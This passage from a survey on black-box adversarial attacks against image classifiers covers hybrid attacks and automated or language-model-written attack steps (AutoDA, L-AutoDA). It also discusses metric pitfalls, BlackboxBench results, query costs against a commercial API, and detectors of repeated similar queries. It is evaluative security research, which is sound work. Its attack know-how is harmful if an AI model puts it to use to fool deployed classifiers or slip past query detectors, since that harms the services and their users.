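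SIA did less well when combined with LGV or the Bayesian attack, although these were among the strongest methods on their own. Both create surrogates by sampling weights near those of one trained network. Zheng and colleagues suggest that SIA's heavily transformed images are further out of distribution for these sampled models than for separately trained ones, which makes the sampled models' gradients less useful.

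They offer this only as a possible explanation and didn't test it. Another possible explanation is that models sampled from one network share its mistakes, which transforming the input can't cancel. Measuring how accurately each kind of surrogate classifies SIA's transformed images would help decide between the two explanations.

Zheng and colleagues left query-based attacks out of this experiment, arguing that limited feedback and query budgets have led researchers to focus on search strategies instead. That explains why such combinations are rare, but it doesn't show that they would fail. Hybrid-Square combines two complete attacks without changing either.

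### Searching for the proposal step automatically

Instead of combining published steps by hand, researchers can fix most of an attack and let a program search for the rest. Fu, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks*, did this for untargeted label-only attacks under ℓ2. Their system, AutoDA, keeps these steps from the Boundary Attack and its successors:

- start from a misclassified image;
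- accept a proposal only if the label is still wrong and the image is closer to the original;
- raise or lower the step size according to how often proposals keep the label wrong.

Only the proposal varies. It is a program of up to 20 operations, such as vector addition and the dot product, and it takes as inputs the clean image x, the current image z, Gaussian noise n and a step size s.

AutoDA generated about 125 billion random programs. It discarded 45.5% because they ignored an input and 54.5% because they failed to bring the image closer in ten trial runs. It tried the remaining 0.028%, or roughly 35 million, on a small classifier that separates aeroplanes from cars.

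The best program uses only ten operations, half as many as the Boundary Attack's proposal in the same language. Its code simplifies to

z′ = z + s²‖n‖² · (x − z) − s · r · n⊥,

where r is the current distance from the clean image and n⊥ is the noise without its component along the line to that image. In other words, the program makes a random sideways move and a step inwards, which is the Boundary Attack's plan. The inward step more than makes up for the distance added by the sideways move whenever s²‖n‖² is less than 1.

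This also explains why the program broke on larger images. Because ‖n‖² is close to the number of pixel values, setting s = 0.01 makes s²‖n‖² about 0.31 on CIFAR-10 but 27 on Inception-v3. Fu and colleagues had to reduce the initial s to 0.001 for ImageNet, which brings s²‖n‖² back down to 0.27.

With fewer than 5,000 queries, the program beat the Boundary Attack, the Evolutionary Attack and Sign-OPT. With more queries, Sign-OPT did slightly better on defended models and ImageNet. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, for example, the program succeeded on 57.4% of images after 20,000 queries and Sign-OPT on 60.3%.

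Fu and colleagues take the resemblance to the Boundary Attack as support for that attack's heuristics. This support is weaker than it seems, because they made the search favour programs that compute the direction and distance to the clean image, and they filtered out programs whose proposals did not all move closer to it. The template also rules out attacks like HopSkipJump, which collect many labels before moving.

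*L-AutoDA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) kept the template and used a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to write the proposal. The model produced ten programs per generation for 20 generations, combining and altering the best ones. Each program's rating was the average ℓ2 distance it reached after at most 8,000 queries on eight CIFAR-10 images. The table gives success rates on 1,000 images, counting a distance below 0.5 as a success.

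| Attack | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 14.7% | 26.2% | 65.5% |
| HopSkipJump | 9.2% | 16.1% | 24.6% |
| L-AutoDA's best program | 0% | 0.5% | 80.3% |

The program probably starts slowly because Guo, Liu and colleagues chose it by its rating at 8,000 queries, so early success didn't count. After 5,000 queries, its average distance was already smaller than the Boundary Attack's, at 0.62 compared with 1.09, but almost no image had crossed the threshold.

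HopSkipJump's poor result is surprising because its own paper reports that it performs far better than the Boundary Attack. The settings may therefore not have suited it. Guo, Liu and colleagues also didn't compare their program with AutoDA's.

If we ignore two terms that are tiny on CIFAR-10, the language model's program is z′ = z + s(x − z) + s · n. Unlike AutoDA's program, it doesn't scale the noise to the remaining distance. If s stayed at its initial 0.001, the average proposal would be farther from the original than z is once the distance fell below about 1.24. The program can get well below that distance only because the template's step-size rule keeps shrinking s.

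Song and colleagues' own attack changes the proposal step more. A language model writes descriptions of edits, such as different weather or a new background, and an image editor applies them. The attack then combines edits and keeps a combination only if it reduces the target's margin, the same acceptance check as in Square Attack. No norm limits these edits, so the success rates aren't comparable with those above.

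### Which steps swap freely

The directions in a gradient estimator are the easiest part to replace. The attacker measures the slope along each direction, so a bad one usually wastes a query or two without moving the image the wrong way. A surrogate's gradient can therefore replace a random direction even when it would work poorly by itself.

Starting points are nearly as easy to swap between attacks, as long as the feedback at the new starting point is informative. The attack may still need new settings. *Copy and Paste* saved further queries by retuning the attack to suit the pasted patches.

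The proposal, the acceptance check and the step size depend on each other much more. For example, Square Attack's random patches need an acceptance check, while NES's estimated steps do not. A new proposal rule may also need a different step size, as AutoDA's program did on ImageNet.

Two changes to an attack can also help more when combined than they do separately. DPAttack's patterned start and its way of dividing the direction into runs helped only when used together, so an experimenter who added one change at a time and dropped any that didn't help would have rejected both.

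## Comparing attacks fairly

The usual measures of improvement can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders, so whether a new step improves an attack depends partly on which measure the experimenter uses.

The attack success rate is the share of images on which an attack reaches its goal within its budgets, but researchers don't all divide by the same number of images. For untargeted attacks, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020) divides by the number of images that the model classified correctly before the attack, since the others need no attack. For targeted attacks, it divides by the total number of images.

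Papers on query-based attacks also report the average and median number of queries, usually over successful attacks only. A decision-based attack that starts from a misclassified image has a 100% success rate if its distance from the original image is not limited. Researchers therefore report the distance after a fixed number of queries, or the share of images within ε of the original.

### When the better attack has the worse average

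Suppose we run two attacks on the same 100 images, with at most 10,000 queries per image. Attack A succeeds on 50 images, using 100 queries each, and fails on the rest. Attack B succeeds on the same 50 with 100 queries each and on the other 50 with 1,900 queries each, so it does at least as well as A on every image.

| Measure | A | B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 100% | B |
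| Average queries, successes only | 100 | 1,000 | A |
| That average divided by the success rate | 200 | 1,000 | A |
| Average on images that both attacks broke | 100 | 100 | neither |
| Average queries, each failure counted as 10,000 | 5,050 | 1,000 | B |

The average over successes makes B look worse because B breaks the hard images. A still appears five times better after dividing by the success rate to account for failures.

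If each failure is counted as using the full query limit, B has the lower average. This count matches the queries the attacker actually makes if A keeps running until the limit. But the gap depends on the limit. With a limit of 2,000 queries, the averages would be 1,050 for A and 1,000 for B.

The same reversal occurs in Chen and Gu's ResNet-50 results. HopSkipJump averaged far fewer queries than Sign-OPT but succeeded on fewer images. If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, the averages are about 8,160 for HopSkipJump and 7,520 for Sign-OPT.

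Plotting the success rate against the number of queries avoids this choice. A's curve rises to 50% at 100 queries and stays there, while B's also reaches 50% at 100 queries but rises to 100% at 1,900. Dong and colleagues recommend this curve and a second one, of the success rate against ε. An attack that minimises distance gives the whole second curve in one run, because the researcher can count the images that ended within each ε. An attack that works within a fixed ε needs a binary search for the smallest ε that succeeds on each image. Dong and colleagues found that which of two defended models is more robust can change along such a curve, so a test at one setting may not show which is more robust overall.

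Distances should also be measured in the norm that the attack tries to minimise. Zheng and colleagues plot the mean squared change per pixel value for decision-based attacks that ran under ℓ∞. In the two-pixel example, the nearest boundary point in ℓ∞ is (0.667, 0.667), with a largest change of 0.167 and a mean squared change of 0.028. The point (0.7, 0.6) has a largest change of 0.2 but a mean squared change of 0.025, so an attack that found it would look better on such a plot despite doing worse in ℓ∞.

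### Comparing published results

*Back in Black* compiles the results of 20 attacks from their original papers and gives a test for whether two success rates are comparable. It records whether a success requires a wrong label, a limited number of queries and a limited distance.

Square Attack succeeded on 92.2% of images on Inception-v3 with ℓ2 distance limited to 5. The ADMM attack of Zhao, Liu and colleagues has a higher success rate on the same network (100% in the text of *Back in Black* and 98% in its table), but it had no limit on distance, so the higher rate doesn't show that the ADMM attack is stronger.

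The test detects this case but is rather coarse. Two attacks can pass it with different values of ε, and it doesn't account for surrogates, so PRGF and Square Attack get the same description. The paper also lists PRGF, Square Attack and RayS as having no query limit, although the original experiments stopped at 10,000 queries.

Two attacks can rank differently even in evaluations that look comparable. In the compiled table, Square Attack averages 73 queries on ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05 and PRGF averages 388, although PRGF uses a surrogate. When Zheng and colleagues ran both attacks themselves on ResNet-50 at ε = 0.03, PRGF clearly outperformed Square Attack. The budget, the images, the surrogate or the code could explain the reversal, but we can't tell which from the published figures.

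Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by running 15 attacks on 16 models themselves. The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models under untargeted attacks with ε = 8/255. BIM is another name for I-FGSM. 𝒩Attack is a score-based attack that learns a distribution around the clean image whose samples are likely to be adversarial. PGD-AT and TRADES are two forms of adversarial training, and RSE is a network that adds random noise to its layers and averages its predictions.

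| Model | White-box BIM | Transferred BIM | NES | 𝒩Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-AT | 48.3% | 70.2% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 56.8% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| RSE | 23.5% | 60.0% | 79.7% | 48.6% |

RSE is the most robust of the four models against NES, but the least robust of the three defended models against white-box BIM. A researcher who tested only NES would recommend the wrong defence. Similarly, the standard model is about as accurate as the two adversarially trained models on the transferred images, but NES reduces its accuracy to zero.

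Across all their tests, Dong and colleagues found that adversarially trained models were the most robust, even against kinds of attack they had not been trained on. Randomised defences worked better against query-based attacks than against others, as one would expect, because noisy answers make an attack's acceptance check less reliable.

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* did similar work for transfer-based attacks. Its benchmark, TA-Bench, runs more than 30 methods on ten ImageNet models to address earlier papers' unfair comparisons and overly narrow choice of surrogates and targets.

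### What BlackboxBench tested

BlackboxBench covers all three families, with 13 decision-based, 16 score-based and 30 transfer-based attacks. Zheng and colleagues count each combination of attack, target model, dataset and setting as one evaluation. Of their 14,950 evaluations, 13,332 test transfer-based attacks, 988 test score-based attacks and 630 test decision-based attacks. Most are of transfer-based attacks because an attacker can send the same perturbed images to many targets, while a query-based attack has to start again for each one.

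The main settings are:

| | Query-based attacks | Transfer-based attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ budget, untargeted | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| ℓ∞ budget, targeted | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Query limit, untargeted | 10,000 | no queries |
| Query limit, targeted | 100,000 | no queries |

The ℓ2 budget is 3 for all attacks except targeted transfer attacks, which get 6, so their success rates are not comparable with those of targeted query-based attacks. The query limit is higher for targeted attacks because most of them would not succeed on even one image within 10,000 queries.

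The ImageNet tests of query-based attacks use 1,000 photographs, one per class. Zheng and colleagues repeated some tests on five random samples of this size and got the same rankings with little variation. That fits the arithmetic, since the standard deviation of a success rate over n independent images is at most 0.5/√n. This is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images but 5 points for 100. Several experiments described earlier used only 100 or 200 images, so gaps of a few points in them may be chance. (Running both attacks on the same images usually makes the comparison less noisy.)

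These attacks did best:

| Family | Best overall | Best in other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-based | CISA | RayS among random searches |
| Score-based | MCG, with PRGF close behind | Square Attack among random searches, SignHunter among gradient estimators |
| Transfer-based, untargeted | SIA | NAA among attacks that change the loss |
| Transfer-based, targeted | Bayesian attack | NAA among attacks that change the loss |

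CISA and MCG are hybrids, so their lead over RayS and Square Attack doesn't show that they search better. Suya and colleagues advise comparing attacks only when the attackers have the same information and resources.

Zheng and colleagues report that decision-based attacks improved steadily from 2017 to 2022. Most score-based attacks before 2022 improved either the success rate or the query count, but not both. Zheng and colleagues credit the later change to adding surrogates, which they describe as a new strategy, although PRGF and Subspace Attack had already used it in 2019.

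The gap between attacks depends heavily on the perturbation budget ε. At 1/255, the best score-based attack, MCG, succeeds on 31% of images, but Square Attack also reaches 31% without a surrogate, and the Parsimonious attack reaches 27%. At 32/255, NES succeeds on 79% and every other score-based attack on 100%. Zheng and colleagues say that attacks with surrogates win at every budget, but at both ends of this range, attacks without surrogates do as well. Strong attacks can be ranked by success rate only at budgets where some of them fail.

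BlackboxBench's average success rates for transfer attacks include results on the surrogates themselves, a problem that also affects the transfer benchmark of Wang and colleagues. BlackboxBench averages over 17 ImageNet models, including ResNet-50, the usual surrogate. Attacks that combine several models use five of the 17 as surrogates. Suppose two attacks both succeed on every image against their own surrogates and on 60% of images against every other model. The attack with one surrogate averages 62.4% and the attack with five averages 71.8%, although they transfer equally well.

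The benchmark also runs most attacks under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, even those designed for only one norm. A weak result under the other norm may be a poor indicator of an attack's strength under the intended one.

BlackboxBench includes only attacks from 2017 to 2023, so it hasn't tested the claims for L-AutoDA (2024), GSBA^K, TtBA and ARS-OPT (2025), or GuidedRay, DPAttack and OTS (2026). The evidence that these attacks improve on older ones comes mainly from their own papers. BlackboxBench also leaves out some attacks from the years it covers, including ZOO, AutoDA and CGBA. For transfer attacks, the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers newer methods such as OPS.

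### Hard images and hard models

Zheng and colleagues ranked images by how many queries the attacks needed against ResNet-50, and found some on which every attack failed or needed very many. They plotted the decision boundaries around these hard images and around easy ones, using two-dimensional slices of the input space. The hard images were far from any boundary, while the easy ones were close to the regions of several other classes.

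This is partly true by definition, because an image far from the boundary in every direction needs a larger perturbation. A slice also shows only one plane, so the nearest boundary may lie outside it.

Easy images are a poor test of how well an attack searches. Suya and colleagues found that Square Attack's first query, made before it has any feedback, already fooled Inception-v3 on about 35% of images. Two attacks with the same starting pattern could perform differently only on the other roughly 65%.

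Image size also affects success rates. When Zheng and colleagues resized ImageNet photographs to between 32 and 400 pixels a side, all the attacks were less successful on the smaller ones. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that tiny changes add up over many pixels. Other things being equal, an attack with the same ε is therefore harder on CIFAR-10's small images than on large photographs.

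To compare architectures, Zheng and colleagues divided the average number of queries by the success rate, the measure that wrongly favours attack A above. This ratio can also mislead about models, because a model may look more robust if the attack eventually succeeds on the hard images than if it fails on them. Most attacks, however, needed more queries and succeeded less often against the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T than against ResNet-50 and VGG-19, so the first two rank as more robust on either measure alone.

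They attribute the difference to smoother, less fragmented decision boundaries in the more complex models. But ViT-B/16 is also more accurate on clean images than ResNet-50 (81.1% compared with 76.1%), and the models were trained differently, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of architecture. None of the newer models resisted white-box attacks, so adversarial examples still exist for them but are harder for black-box attacks to find.

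### Adversarially trained models

Zheng and colleagues also ran targeted ℓ∞ attacks, with up to 100,000 queries, on two adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks and on the noise defence RND. OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image. QEBA and two related attacks succeeded on about 40%, and RayS and Sign Flip on more than 70%. Among score-based attacks, MCG did best, with a success rate only 10–15% lower than on the undefended network.

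One of the two networks was trained only on perturbations of 1/255, about an eighth of the attack's budget, so it was a weak test. The RayS result is also hard to reconcile with *GuidedRay*'s targeted ImageNet tests, where RayS failed completely. BlackboxBench allows ten times as many queries, and its version of RayS may start differently.

According to Zheng and colleagues, adversarial training mainly lowers the success rate of attacks and leaves query counts about the same. The query counts may stay the same only because they are averaged over successful attacks. If adversarial training made every image harder to attack, attacks on the hardest images would fail and drop out of the average, which could then remain unchanged.

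In their transfer tests, adversarial images usually transferred best between models with the same kind of training. The best surrogate for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was an adversarially trained ConvNeXt, not the standard ResNet-50. The exception was the standard ResNet-50, which was vulnerable to images from every surrogate. The perturbation budget was 0.03 (about 8/255), which is between the budgets in the conflicting studies of robust surrogates described earlier. The result resembles those at 4/255.

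To explain the pattern, Zheng and colleagues measured which spatial frequencies affect each model's output. Standard models responded fairly evenly to most frequencies but did not respond to some, including very low ones. Adversarially trained models relied mainly on the frequencies that did not affect standard models. A perturbation computed on one kind of model would then have much of its effect at frequencies to which the other kind is least sensitive.

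### Why the families have no single ranking

Decision-based and score-based attacks use queries to the target, while transfer-based attacks use gradient computations on a surrogate, which itself needs training data. BlackboxBench calls both the number of queries and the number of surrogate iterations the "query number budget", although only queries give the attacker information from the target.

One attack is clearly better than another if it uses no more of any resource and less of at least one. Otherwise, the ranking depends on how much the attacker values each resource. For example, in tests by Song and colleagues, MCG's successful attacks on ResNet-50 averaged 4.2 queries but took about 17 minutes of computing per image. Square Attack averaged 73 queries in its own paper.

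Guo, Gardner and colleagues paid 0.15 cents per query for Google Cloud Vision. At that price, the 69 queries MCG saves are worth about ten cents. Even ignoring its 19 hours of training, MCG is the cheaper attack only if 17 minutes of computing cost less than that. If the service allowed only 20 queries per image, though, the price would hardly matter and MCG would probably be the better choice. These figures come from different experiments, so the calculation illustrates the trade-off but doesn't rank the two attacks.

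Training data is the resource most often left out when experiments compare attacks. An attacker who downloads a surrogate doesn't have to collect any data, but in most ImageNet tests the surrogate was trained on the same images as the target. Suya and colleagues cite earlier work in which attack success fell significantly without this overlap, so these tests probably overstate how well transfer attacks work against a model trained on private data.

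They also suggest varying the amount of data in the experiment. A method that trains its own surrogate must fail below some amount of data, but papers rarely report that amount. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the method beats one that needs no data.

### Equal running time

Papers on transfer attacks usually give every attack the same number of iterations, often ten for untargeted attacks. Targeted attacks have no established standard, though the paper on MI-FGSM used 40. Suya and colleagues argue that these numbers are arbitrary. Attackers care about their success rate within the time they have, and some attacks take much longer per iteration than others.

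One study compared 11 attacks built on I-FGSM, using four surrogates and 100 ImageNet images. In targeted attacks on DenseNet201, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse after 100 iterations than SMI-FGSM, which combines gradients from different regions of the image. But MIDI-FGSM runs nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both attacks had 30 minutes for each batch of five images.

The ranking of query-based attacks can also depend on whether they are compared by number of queries or by running time. BayesOpt, a label-only attack, fits a statistical model to all the earlier answers and uses it to choose the next query. On Inception-v3, Suya and colleagues found that BayesOpt succeeded more often than RayS at low query counts, but that RayS did much better for the same running time. BayesOpt maintains a matrix that compares every query with every other, so 1,000 queries give a million entries.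 An attacker who pays for each query might prefer BayesOpt, while one running an encrypted copy of the model on their own hardware would prefer RayS.

Running time has drawbacks as a measure because it depends on the hardware, the quality of the code and the number of images processed at once. Suya and colleagues used batches of five so that the attack that used the most memory would fit on their graphics card. Attacks that used less memory could have processed more images in parallel, so even a comparison at equal running time may have understated their speed. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that counting operations also has merits.

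The choice of task can matter as much as how an attack's resource use is measured. Suya and colleagues found that almost all transfer attacks on standard models approach 100% success when the perturbation budget is large, which makes the attacks hard to distinguish. When they halved the budget to 8/255, the success rates of some attacks fell below 60%. On an adversarially trained Inception-v3, the success rates of the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points.

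One hard test is not enough to compare attacks, because their rankings also differ between hard tests. SMIMI-FGSM, which adds momentum to SMI-FGSM, did well in most settings, but two variance-tuning attacks beat it on another robust model.

### Services that look for similar queries

Query counts also don't measure the risk of detection. Query-based attacks usually send many slightly different versions of one image, so a service can store past queries and raise an alarm when too many resemble each other. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, point out that innocent users also send similar images, such as consecutive frames from a security camera.

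Their detector therefore adds a second check. An attack chooses each query based on earlier answers, so its scores tend to follow a pattern over time. Lee and colleagues expect no such pattern in the scores of innocent frames. In their experiments, the detector's true positive rate reached 100% on the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, SimBA and Square Attack. Its false positive rate was at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier detector.

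Even a 6% false alarm rate could be high in practice. If the rate applies to whole sequences of queries and one sequence in 1,000 is an attack, the service gets about 60 false alarms for each real attack. Still, the reported rates show that an attack that succeeds in a benchmark without a detector might fail against a service that has one.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. **Give every attack the same resources.** State what feedback the attacker gets, which surrogates they have and what data those models trained on. Include attacks that need less information as baselines.
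2. **Use the same images for every attack.** Choose images that all the target models classify correctly, and use about 1,000 if differences of a few percentage points matter. Count failed starts as failures.
3. **Match the norm and the budgets.** Use the same ε and query limit throughout, and note which attacks were not designed for the chosen norm.
4. **Plot success against queries.** If the paper gives a single average, it should count failures at the query limit.
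5. **Keep surrogates out of the transfer average.** The rate should cover only models that the attacker could not differentiate.
6. **Include hard settings.** Test targeted attacks, a smaller ε and more than one adversarially trained model.
7. **Report the computing cost.** Give the running time, the hardware and any training before the attack. Run transfer attacks until success on the target levels off, and report the whole curve.
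8. **Tune the older attacks as carefully as the new one.** For a hybrid, also try a transfer attack followed by an ordinary query-based attack.
9. **Test a new step by itself and in combination.** Keep the rest of the attack fixed when measuring what the step contributes.
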